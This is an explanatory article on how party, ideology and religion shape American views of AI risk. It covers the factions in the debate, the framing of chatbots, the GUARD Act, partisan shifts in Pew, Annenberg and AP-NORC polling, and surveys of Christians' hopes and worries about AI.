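# How politics and religion shape views of AI risk

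## What is being disagreed about, and who is disagreeing?

AI risk is any serious harm that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI). Lost jobs fall under it, and so do chatbots that draw children into self-harm and biased software that turns down a loan. At the far end stands loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, which in the worst case would mean human extinction. Warnings of that kind usually concern superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used that name for AI in general, a much looser sense.)

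Americans disagree about all of these dangers, and their politics and religion shape the disagreement. But the camps do not match the two parties. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes "a debate among a range of competing voices and ideologies".

### Four separate disagreements

People who argue about AI risk may disagree about which harms to fear, how likely those harms are, what rules to adopt, or whom to trust to make them. People switch between these questions without noticing, and then talk past each other.

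Nobody in the debate wants human extinction, so the disagreement is largely about how likely it is. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR (2025) that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then at Meta, had dismissed such warnings a year earlier. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) quotes his objection that someone should first have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. LeCun was judging how probable the danger is, which doesn't imply that he is indifferent to human survival.

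The dispute over harm to children is mostly about rules. The GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to show empathy and give emotional support) for minors. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the goal "laudable" but rejects the ban as an attack on free speech that also excludes parents. A narrower bill from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, would make companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots. Bereaved families opposed weaker substitutes in a letter reported in Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). They did not name the Cruz–Schatz bill, but they warned against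 "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Party doesn't explain who backs which bill, since both have sponsors from both parties, and neither does the amount of worry.

Trust matters in the fight over preemption, a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, saw the order as support for industry lobbyists against the consumers and advocates who had spent years pushing for state laws. Some conservatives are also suspicious of the industry's influence. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained, in Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Trump's "primary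 adviser is a representative of Big Tech", referring to David Sacks. Someone who wants strict rules for AI may therefore oppose a single national law simply because they expect the industry to write it.

### One chatbot, four frames

Framing an issue means presenting it so that some of its features and values stand out, which can change how people judge it. For example, politicians and journalists presented ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, in quite different ways within a few weeks of each other.

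In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on chatbots as a danger to children, and his office's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) named ChatGPT alongside Character.AI and Meta. A week later NPR presented ChatGPT as a product of the same advances that, according to people it called "AI doomers", make it harder to keep AI from outsmarting humans. In November Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI about censorship. According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), he did so because European law counts ChatGPT as a "very large online platform" and he suspected that foreign demands for content moderation would affect Americans' speech. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) adds that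 Jordan also had British and Brazilian rules in mind.

People can just as easily see a program that drafts letters and code as a threat to jobs. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht thinks this framing would suit Democrats particularly well, since they could accuse Republicans of selling out workers to the technology companies, while Republicans would have to attack their own allies to use it.

All four cases involve the same software, but the value at stake differs (a child's safety, human survival, free speech, a wage), so the obvious remedy differs too. An age limit does nothing about censorship, and someone who fears censorship may see the limit as more of it.

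The labels used in a poll may affect people's answers a good deal. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites November 2025 polling by David Shor in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability of plus 34, while "Big Tech" as a category had minus 2. The poll was not a framing experiment, and Saunders took the figures from a report by the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group with industry ties. People may also think of products when asked about a named company and of power when asked about Big Tech. Still, a 36-point gap is reason enough to check the wording of AI polls before comparing them.

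An elite cue, unlike a frame, is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what supporters should think of an unfamiliar issue. The idea comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 work. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of American views on immigration, summarises later research as finding that cues tend to work best when the issue is complex, when people know little about politics or take little part in it, and when the cue fits what they already believe. AI seems to meet the first two conditions for many voters. But the same research has not established how much people rely on cues, and the cues on AI conflict. A Republican who followed both Hawley and Jordan in the autumn of 2025 heard from Hawley that chatbot companies restrain their products too little, and from Jordan that governments may be pressing those companies to restrain speech too much.

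Finally, polarisation is a widening gap between the views of two parties' supporters. It is easy to confuse with a change in the average view. Suppose 40 per cent of each party's supporters fear some AI harm, and a year later 60 per cent of each do. The public has become more worried but no more polarised. If the figures had instead moved to 60 per cent in one party and 20 per cent in the other, and the parties were of equal size, the public would have become more polarised while the average stayed at 40 per cent.

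### The groups

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Republicans who want fast AI development and light regulation. Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen belong to it. Many of its members lean towards accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes the central moral idea of accelerationism as a debt to future generations, based on the belief that AI will save lives.

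The populist right is the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large companies, including technology companies, and puts workers and the nation first. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, is its best-known voice on AI. *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), published in the conservative magazine Chronicles, calls the populists' partnership with the tech right an "alliance of expedience". Social conservatives overlap with the populists but put family, religion and inherited ways of life first. Their writers and thinkers are usually called "traditionalists" here.

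Liberals and the left mostly favour regulation but differ over how far it should go. Liberals tend to look to agencies and courts to curb abuses, while people further left ask who owns the technology and who profits from it. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) gives a small example from New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. The progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez had earlier called for a three-year pause.

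The AI safety camp consists of researchers, donors and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It shares its origins with some of the people who build the technology. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins the camp's story around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. The teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the camp's most pessimistic voice, wrote there alongside Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind.

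The AI ethics camp, to which the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru belongs, is mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) argues that both this camp and the safety camp want "alignment", AI that accords with human values, but that the safety camp treats it as a problem of control and the ethics camp as one of justice. Across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, the study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp, although about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify some 3,500 papers and counted 95.4 per cent as disengaged from the other field. Most of these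 ignored the other field, and only 32 papers were classed as openly confrontational.

### A map of the factions, and who drew it

Several writers have tried to classify these groups, and the classifications have become broader. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) covered only the technology industry. Six months later, Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) included people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by the practical problems of chatbots and deepfakes, and people motivated by revenue or national security. The most detailed recent attempt, Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), names six factions: Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. The AI Populists are mostly progressive and see the problem as who controls AI,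 more than the technology itself.

Kate Gage made *The AI Factions* as executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, and neither she nor the institute is politically neutral. The institute exists to help "progressive organizations" adopt new technology, and Higher Ground Labs, announcing its launch, said it would serve Democratic groups and the progressive movement. Gage spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to a staff biography on *Our team*. This standpoint shows in the guide's September 2026 edition, which gives the AI Populists their own page and uses the term "tech oligarchy" in describing their analysis. *The AI Factions* gives social conservatives and churches no faction of their own, though a guide written from inside a church would surely have included one.

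The guide is most useful as a glossary. Gage lists words that several factions use and that mean something different in each.

| Word | Who is speaking | What they mean, according to Gage |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | AI Safety | preventing human extinction |
| "Safety" | AI Ethics | preventing bias and discrimination |
| "Safety" | MAGA Populists | protecting children |
| "Safety" | Tech Right | regulatory capture in disguise: rules that big companies shape to their own advantage |
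| "Democratize AI" | Andreessen's firm, a16z | open-source AI and deregulation |
| "Democratize AI" | Mozilla, AI Populists | public ownership and access |
| "Accountability" | AI Safety | tests of AI models |
| "Accountability" | AI Populists | antitrust action and subpoenas |

A senator who promises "AI safety" can therefore win applause from people who want incompatible laws. The phrase's meaning also changes over time. In 2024, Axios traced how it referred first to fears of extinction, then to bias in lending and policing, and after 2022 to the filters that companies put on chatbots. Axios also found that Elon Musk used it to mean removing such filters to protect against censorship. Gage's list, which Gage calls a sampling, doesn't include Musk's meaning, but Jordan's subpoena suggests that the worry about censorship has survived.

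### Party, ideology and religion

A person's party is the organisation they support at elections. Ideology is a set of beliefs about how government and society should work, and religion covers faith, practice and belonging. The two big American parties each contain several ideologies. *Mapping the Six-Party System on the 2026 Electoral Terrain*, from the left-wing magazine Convergence, counts six ideological blocs across the two parties.

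In the United States, party, ideology and religion overlap only partly. White evangelical Protestants vote heavily Republican and people without a religion lean Democratic, but Black Protestants, many of them just as devout, vote mostly for Democrats. If a poll finds that Republicans worry more about some AI harm, the reason could therefore be party loyalty, conservative belief or churchgoing. Researchers can begin to separate these only by comparing people who differ in one but are alike in the other two.

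The GUARD Act shows that people with different politics, religious beliefs and reasons for concern can support the same bill. Its author, Senator Josh Hawley, is a Republican, and its first cosponsors included the Democrats Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, published by Hawley's office, lists the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, and the National Parents Union among the bill's supporters. A Christian may object to AI companions because God made human beings in his own image (the *imago Dei* of Jewish and Christian teaching), which gives them a dignity no machine can have. A secular Democrat may object after reading about teenage suicides. On the opposing side of the wider argument about age checks, Gage notes that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, signed a joint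 letter with Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets.

Sanders and Schneier believe that Trump's December 2025 order made the ideological lines on AI clearer. Five months after they wrote, Axios told readers not to expect clear-cut Republican and Democratic platforms before the elections, and pointed to progressives and libertarians joining forces over surveillance. Both can be right, because the order clarified the divisions between factions that don't match party lines.

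### Timeline

- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic, a company with roots in the AI safety camp; Gebru launches the Distributed AI Research Institute, a home for the ethics camp.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March–May 2023:** Musk and others call for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, as Semafor reported; the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then sign a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, recalls.
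- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, by Gage's account.
- **December 2025:** Trump's executive order sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- **30 April 2026:** The Senate Judiciary Committee passes the GUARD Act unanimously, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).
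- **By August 2026:** New York becomes the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, as Axios reported.
- **November–December 2026:** Democrats flip more than 40 House seats in the midterm elections; AI-focused political groups, which had spent $72.3 million by Gage's count of 6 November, must file their post-election accounts by 3 December.

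## Do Republicans and Democrats fear AI differently?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI in general. They differ on how fast it should develop, on a few specific harms, and most of all on whom they trust to control it. Much of this difference is new, and on several measures the parties have swapped positions since 2024.

### How Democrats caught up

The longest series of polls comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel from randomly drawn home addresses. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the answers by party, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Among Democrats, the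 share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Republicans had been the more concerned party since the series began, but the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50 per cent.

That puts Republicans at 59 per cent in 2023, 13 points above Democrats. By 2025 the gap on this question had closed, but Americans overall were about as worried as before, with the national figure slipping only from 52 to 50 per cent.

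The change of president in January 2025 may have reassured some Republicans, but it can't explain most of the rise in Democrats' concern, which was fastest between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. ChatGPT appeared in those years, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

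### Confidence in the government: a worked example

In August 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump, Pew asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists five possible answers, from "a great deal" to "none", and a sixth for people who weren't sure. The table combines the answers "not too much" and "none". It also covers a companion question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The party figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults.

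| Little or no confidence in | Group | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US government | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US government | All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| US companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| US companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| US companies | All adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government, but in 2026 they were 13 points less likely. The gap swung by 29 points, although the national figure moved by only 5.

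The national figure rose by only 5 points because the two parties moved in opposite directions. About 46 per cent of Pew's 2026 sample were Republicans or leaned Republican, so the 9-point fall in that group took about 4 points off the national figure (0.46 × 9). About 49 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so their 20-point rise added almost 10 (0.49 × 20). The net rise is nearly 6 points, which differs slightly from Pew's published 5 because of rounding and because some people lean to neither party.

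The most likely explanation is that many people took "the U.S. government" to mean the president and his officials. The administration changed between the two surveys, and confidence rose among supporters of the party that took over and fell among supporters of the other. Some people may also have switched parties without changing their opinion, but that could hardly account for a 29-point swing.

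An earlier survey helps to date the reversal. In March 2025, about nine weeks after Trump's inauguration, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted it at least to some extent. The question was worded differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with later ones, but Republicans were already the more trusting party. The Senate had not yet voted on the moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump's order against those laws was nine months away. This suggests that the change of president mattered more at first than anything Trump did about AI.

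Most Democrats still thought AI could be regulated effectively. In the same survey, 54 per cent of them trusted the European Union to do it, 18 points more than trusted the United States. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Large majorities in both parties distrusted China, including 81 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of Democrats.

Republicans moved less than half as far as Democrats on the government question, and 61 per cent still lacked confidence in a government that their own party ran. Many conservatives doubt that any government regulates well, which would limit how much a Republican president can reassure them. Similarly, in a CBS News (2026) poll of 13–15 May, 67 per cent of Americans thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents largely shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided.

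### Companies

Republicans and Democrats also moved apart in their confidence in companies, even though only the government changed hands in January 2025. The gap grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points by February 2026, a smaller change than for the government. Confidence in companies nationally did not change.

Brand reputations have shifted in the same way. In the annual Axios and Harris Poll ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that Big Tech had looked "more left, more progressive" for a decade and that AI companies had now shifted to the right. Trump's support for the industry is an obvious possible reason, though Axios also points out that the young people who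 fear for entry-level jobs lean Democratic.

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, is an exception. It came 15th overall, far above OpenAI at 68th, and Republicans' and Democrats' scores for it were only 1 point apart. Earlier in the year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply adopted the administration's view of each company, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. Perhaps the dispute only cancelled out the advantage that AI companies now have among Republicans. Few people may also have heard about it, since just 6 per cent of Americans told Pew in February that they used Claude, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT.

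Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the parties have switched places in their confidence that AI will act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that it would. By the summer of 2026, 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans were. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent. The 5,154 respondents came from a non-random online sample, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than Pew's, but the direction is the same.

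In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. This was the largest fall in any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. Pew and Rutgers instead compare 2026 with 2024, when Biden was still president. All three results would make sense if Republicans came to trust AI companies more after the 2024 election and have lost a little of that trust since.

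### Shared aims and different fears

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. They found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI in the US was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

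The poll also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave promoting innovation the same rating. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on all three, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental damage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

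Republicans and Democrats both want humans to control AI but disagree about how fast it should develop, possibly because Trump had opposed slowing it down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. A Republican who agrees with him can want strict human control and still think the pace is about right.

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years on each item in the table below. The figures, from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are the shares who expected a somewhat or very negative effect.

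| Expected effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 41% | 36% | 5 | 47% | 30% | 17 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | 72% | 64% | 8 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 | 63% | 43% | 20 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 | 51% | 29% | 22 |
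| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | 67% | 35% | 32 |

With samples of 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, a party gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. The gap on AI's overall effect is smaller than that, and the gaps on privacy and children are only just larger. The gap on the environment is far too large to be chance, but it probably has as much to do with the parties' older disagreements about climate and pollution as with AI.

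Democrats were, if anything, more likely than Republicans to expect AI to make children less safe online, even though Josh Hawley and other Republicans have made child safety a leading theme of their attacks on chatbot companies.

Republicans are less likely than Democrats to expect AI to harm jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that half of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats foresaw a negative effect. Among employed people surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, 32 per cent of Republicans and half of Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Yet AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to protect workers. On medical research, Annenberg found that 57 per cent of each party expected AI to do good.

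Opposition to data centres shows how the public can become more worried without becoming more polarised. Between the spring and summer surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. It rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties, if anything, narrowed from 18 points to 15. A different mix of people can't explain the rise, since 93 per cent of the spring respondents also answered in the summer.

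Small changes in wording affect how people answer poll questions about AI and international competition. When Annenberg asked in the spring how AI would affect "U.S. competition with China", 5 per cent expected a positive effect and 43 per cent a negative one. When Fox News asked voters about American competitiveness with other countries, 38 per cent said AI helped and 32 per cent said it hurt. Annenberg's respondents may have been thinking of a more dangerous rivalry, while Fox's may have had a stronger economy in mind.

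### Age and sex

On almost every line of the table, young adults differ from old ones at least as much as Democrats differ from Republicans. Because the age groups are smaller than the party groups, an age gap has to reach about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Five of the seven age gaps are that large. On the environment, the gap between people under 30 and people over 65 is 32 points, one and a half times the gap between the parties.

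Between 2023 and June 2026, adults under 30 overtook those aged 50 to 64 in their concern about AI. In 2023, McClain and Park show, 42 per cent of the younger group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59 per cent of the older group. By June 2026, the younger group's share had risen to 55 per cent and the older group's had fallen to 47. The share among people over 65 stayed near 60 per cent throughout.

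The shift by age resembles the shift by party, and the two may be partly the same. Young Americans lean Democratic, so if they grow more worried for their own reasons, such as a poor job market for graduates, average worry among Democrats rises even if no one takes a cue from a politician. Young Democrats could also be turning against AI because Trump supports it. To separate the effects of age and party, pollsters would have to compare Republicans and Democrats of the same age.

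Age can't explain the whole gap between the parties, however. In Annenberg's summer survey, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI ranged from 64 to 74 per cent across age groups, but from 58 to 80 per cent across parties.

Sex also complicates comparisons between the parties. Pew Research Center devotes a separate part of its 2026 study to "the gender gap in AI". American women vote more Democratic than men, so if one sex fears AI more, that will also appear as a difference between the parties, even if politics has nothing to do with it.

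### Fear of human extinction

Poll results on loss-of-control risk vary widely with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat" concerned). Four months earlier, the magazine The Argument had asked 3,008 registered voters about likelihood instead of concern. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

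Most of the difference probably comes from the wording. A person can be somewhat concerned about an event they consider unlikely, as most people are about a house fire. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change, because warnings about rogue AI agents had multiplied over the summer.

The national figure of 73 per cent is compatible with a party gap of almost 60 points, and also with no gap at all. Suppose that 46 per cent of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, as in Pew's sample. If everyone else were concerned, they would account for 54 of the 73 points. The other 19 would come from Republicans, of whom about 41 per cent would be concerned.

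The same arithmetic gives much firmer evidence that most supporters of both parties favour safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If the remaining 14 per cent all supported the same party, about 70 per cent of that party's supporters, including those who only lean towards it, would still be in favour.

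Most Americans (52 per cent) also told Quinnipiac that they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents, which 33 per cent chose as the greater worry. Twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI's development, but not stop it. The largest group in Quinnipiac's poll (47 per cent) also wanted to slow it, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

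### Is AI "not partisan"?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to see AI as a risk to society, but they may differ in how severe they think its harms will be. Pollsters often describe the issue as nonpartisan. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) calls it "relatively nonpartisan" because 84.2 per cent of Republicans, 85.2 per cent of Democrats and 86.8 per cent of independents see AI as at least somewhat risky for society. That category combines mild and severe worry and includes nearly everyone, so it can't show much difference between the parties. In Annenberg's summer survey, for example, 45 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans expected a "very negative" effect on children's safety online, a slightly wider gap than for negative answers as a whole.

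Annenberg analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. made a similar claim about regulation after the spring survey: "The demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." In that survey, 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. By June and July the figures were 80 per cent of Democrats, 61 per cent of independents and 58 per cent of Republicans. Annenberg's later tables also put independents at 61 per cent in the spring, so the apparent fall among them is not real. That spring group had only 162 people, including those who named no party.

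The claim holds in one sense, since majorities of both parties want more regulation. But the summer gap of 22 points is not trivial. It reflects Republicans' greater satisfaction with the present rules, as 31 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats. Only 9 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats thought it had done too much, so very few voters in either party share the tech right's complaint that AI has too many rules.

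The gap nearly disappears when the question is about the policy itself. In a Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government *has done*, which in 2026 partly means judging Trump. The two surveys used different kinds of samples, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Pew's finding that the parties move apart when a question involves whoever holds power.

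Republicans and Democrats differ most when a question names politicians. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73 per cent said yes, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest among the eight issues Annenberg tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

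This explanation fits the question about speed less neatly. AP-NORC's wording mentioned neither the government nor Trump, yet the parties were 22 points apart. Trump had publicly rejected a slowdown shortly before, and some Republicans may have followed his cue, but a single survey can't show whether they did. In February, 63 per cent of Americans overall told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the pace has grown since then.

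Neither party has won most Americans' trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the beginning of March had similar results, with 33 per cent saying both parties were inadequate on AI policy and another 24 per cent seeing little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage among voters in September, only days before AP-NORC found a near tie among all adults. Because so many people trust neither party, a lead may depend heavily on whom the pollster includes and whether "neither" is an option.

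## Are religious people more worried about AI?

On the whole, religious people are no more worried about AI than others. Practising Christians in the United States are about as likely as other Americans to call AI a threat, and more likely to say that it improves their lives. But they worry more about what AI will do to religion, and Protestant pastors are much more wary than the people in their churches. These findings come from surveys of believers, whose views may differ from official church teaching.

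### Hopeful and worried at once

The most detailed recent figures come from Barna, a polling firm that specialises in American Christianity. It surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. Barna counts people as practising Christians if they identify as Christian, say their faith is very important in their lives and have been to church within the past month.

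Its partner in the research was Gloo, which sells technology to churches. A Gloo executive said in Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024) that believers had a "moral imperative" to understand how they might use AI for good. Gloo has an obvious interest in findings that Christians are taking up AI, though the same surveys also found plenty of worry.

The table combines figures from three Barna reports: *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) and one on how often people use AI.

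| | All US adults | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |
| AI is making the world a better place | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| I use AI often in my personal life | 31% | 44% | 16% |
| I worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |

Barna also sorted people by whether they saw high or low opportunity and high or low risk in AI. Among practising Christians, 19 per cent saw both high opportunity and high risk, compared with 10 per cent of non-practising Christians and 7 per cent of people with no faith. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, takes this to mean that people see more promise and more trouble in AI as their faith deepens.

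To be in that group, a person has to agree both that AI is making the world a better place and that it creates more problems than it solves, which are nearly opposite claims. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey contains. If practising Christians do this more than others, they would score high on both scales without holding stronger views.

Barna's results by age are another reason to suspect that its scales measure a readiness to agree as well as worry. Barna counted 6 per cent of baby boomers as seeing high risk, against 38 per cent of Generation Z. Yet in Pew's surveys about 60 per cent of people over 65 are more concerned than excited about AI, a slightly higher share than among adults under 30. Barna also notes that millennials and Generation Z give the "high opportunity, high risk" answers about as often as practising Christians do, so age and familiarity with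 AI may matter as much as faith.

### Worry about the faith

In September 2025 Lifeway Research, an evangelical polling organisation, asked 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month whether they agreed with a narrower statement: "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." According to *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, 61 per cent agreed, 28 per cent disagreed and 11 per cent weren't sure.

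Agreement was higher among churchgoers with evangelical beliefs (67 per cent) than among other churchgoers (55 per cent). Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs only if they strongly agree that the Bible is their highest authority, that it is very important for them to encourage non-Christians to trust in Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive eternal salvation.

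This question measures worry about a religion. Someone might agree because chatbots garble doctrine, or because a pastor has started writing sermons with one, without having thought about job losses or loss-of-control risk. It also makes sense that evangelicals agree more often, because if salvation depends on trusting in Christ, a machine that teaches something false about him endangers souls. The 12-point gap may therefore reflect how much evangelicals think is at stake more than how dangerous they think AI is. Because Lifeway interviewed only churchgoers, its survey can't show whether churchgoers worry more than other people.

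Education may also explain part of the gap. Churchgoers with some college education but no degree were more likely to be concerned (67 per cent) than those with a bachelor's degree (56 per cent). Lifeway compared one characteristic at a time, so a difference in schooling could show up as a difference in belief.

Barna found similar worries among practising Christians, 73 per cent of whom were concerned about people losing their faith because of AI and 65 per cent about AI replacing God. But 48 per cent would trust AI at least somewhat with their own spiritual growth, and 34 per cent thought its spiritual advice was just as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 30 per cent of all adults.

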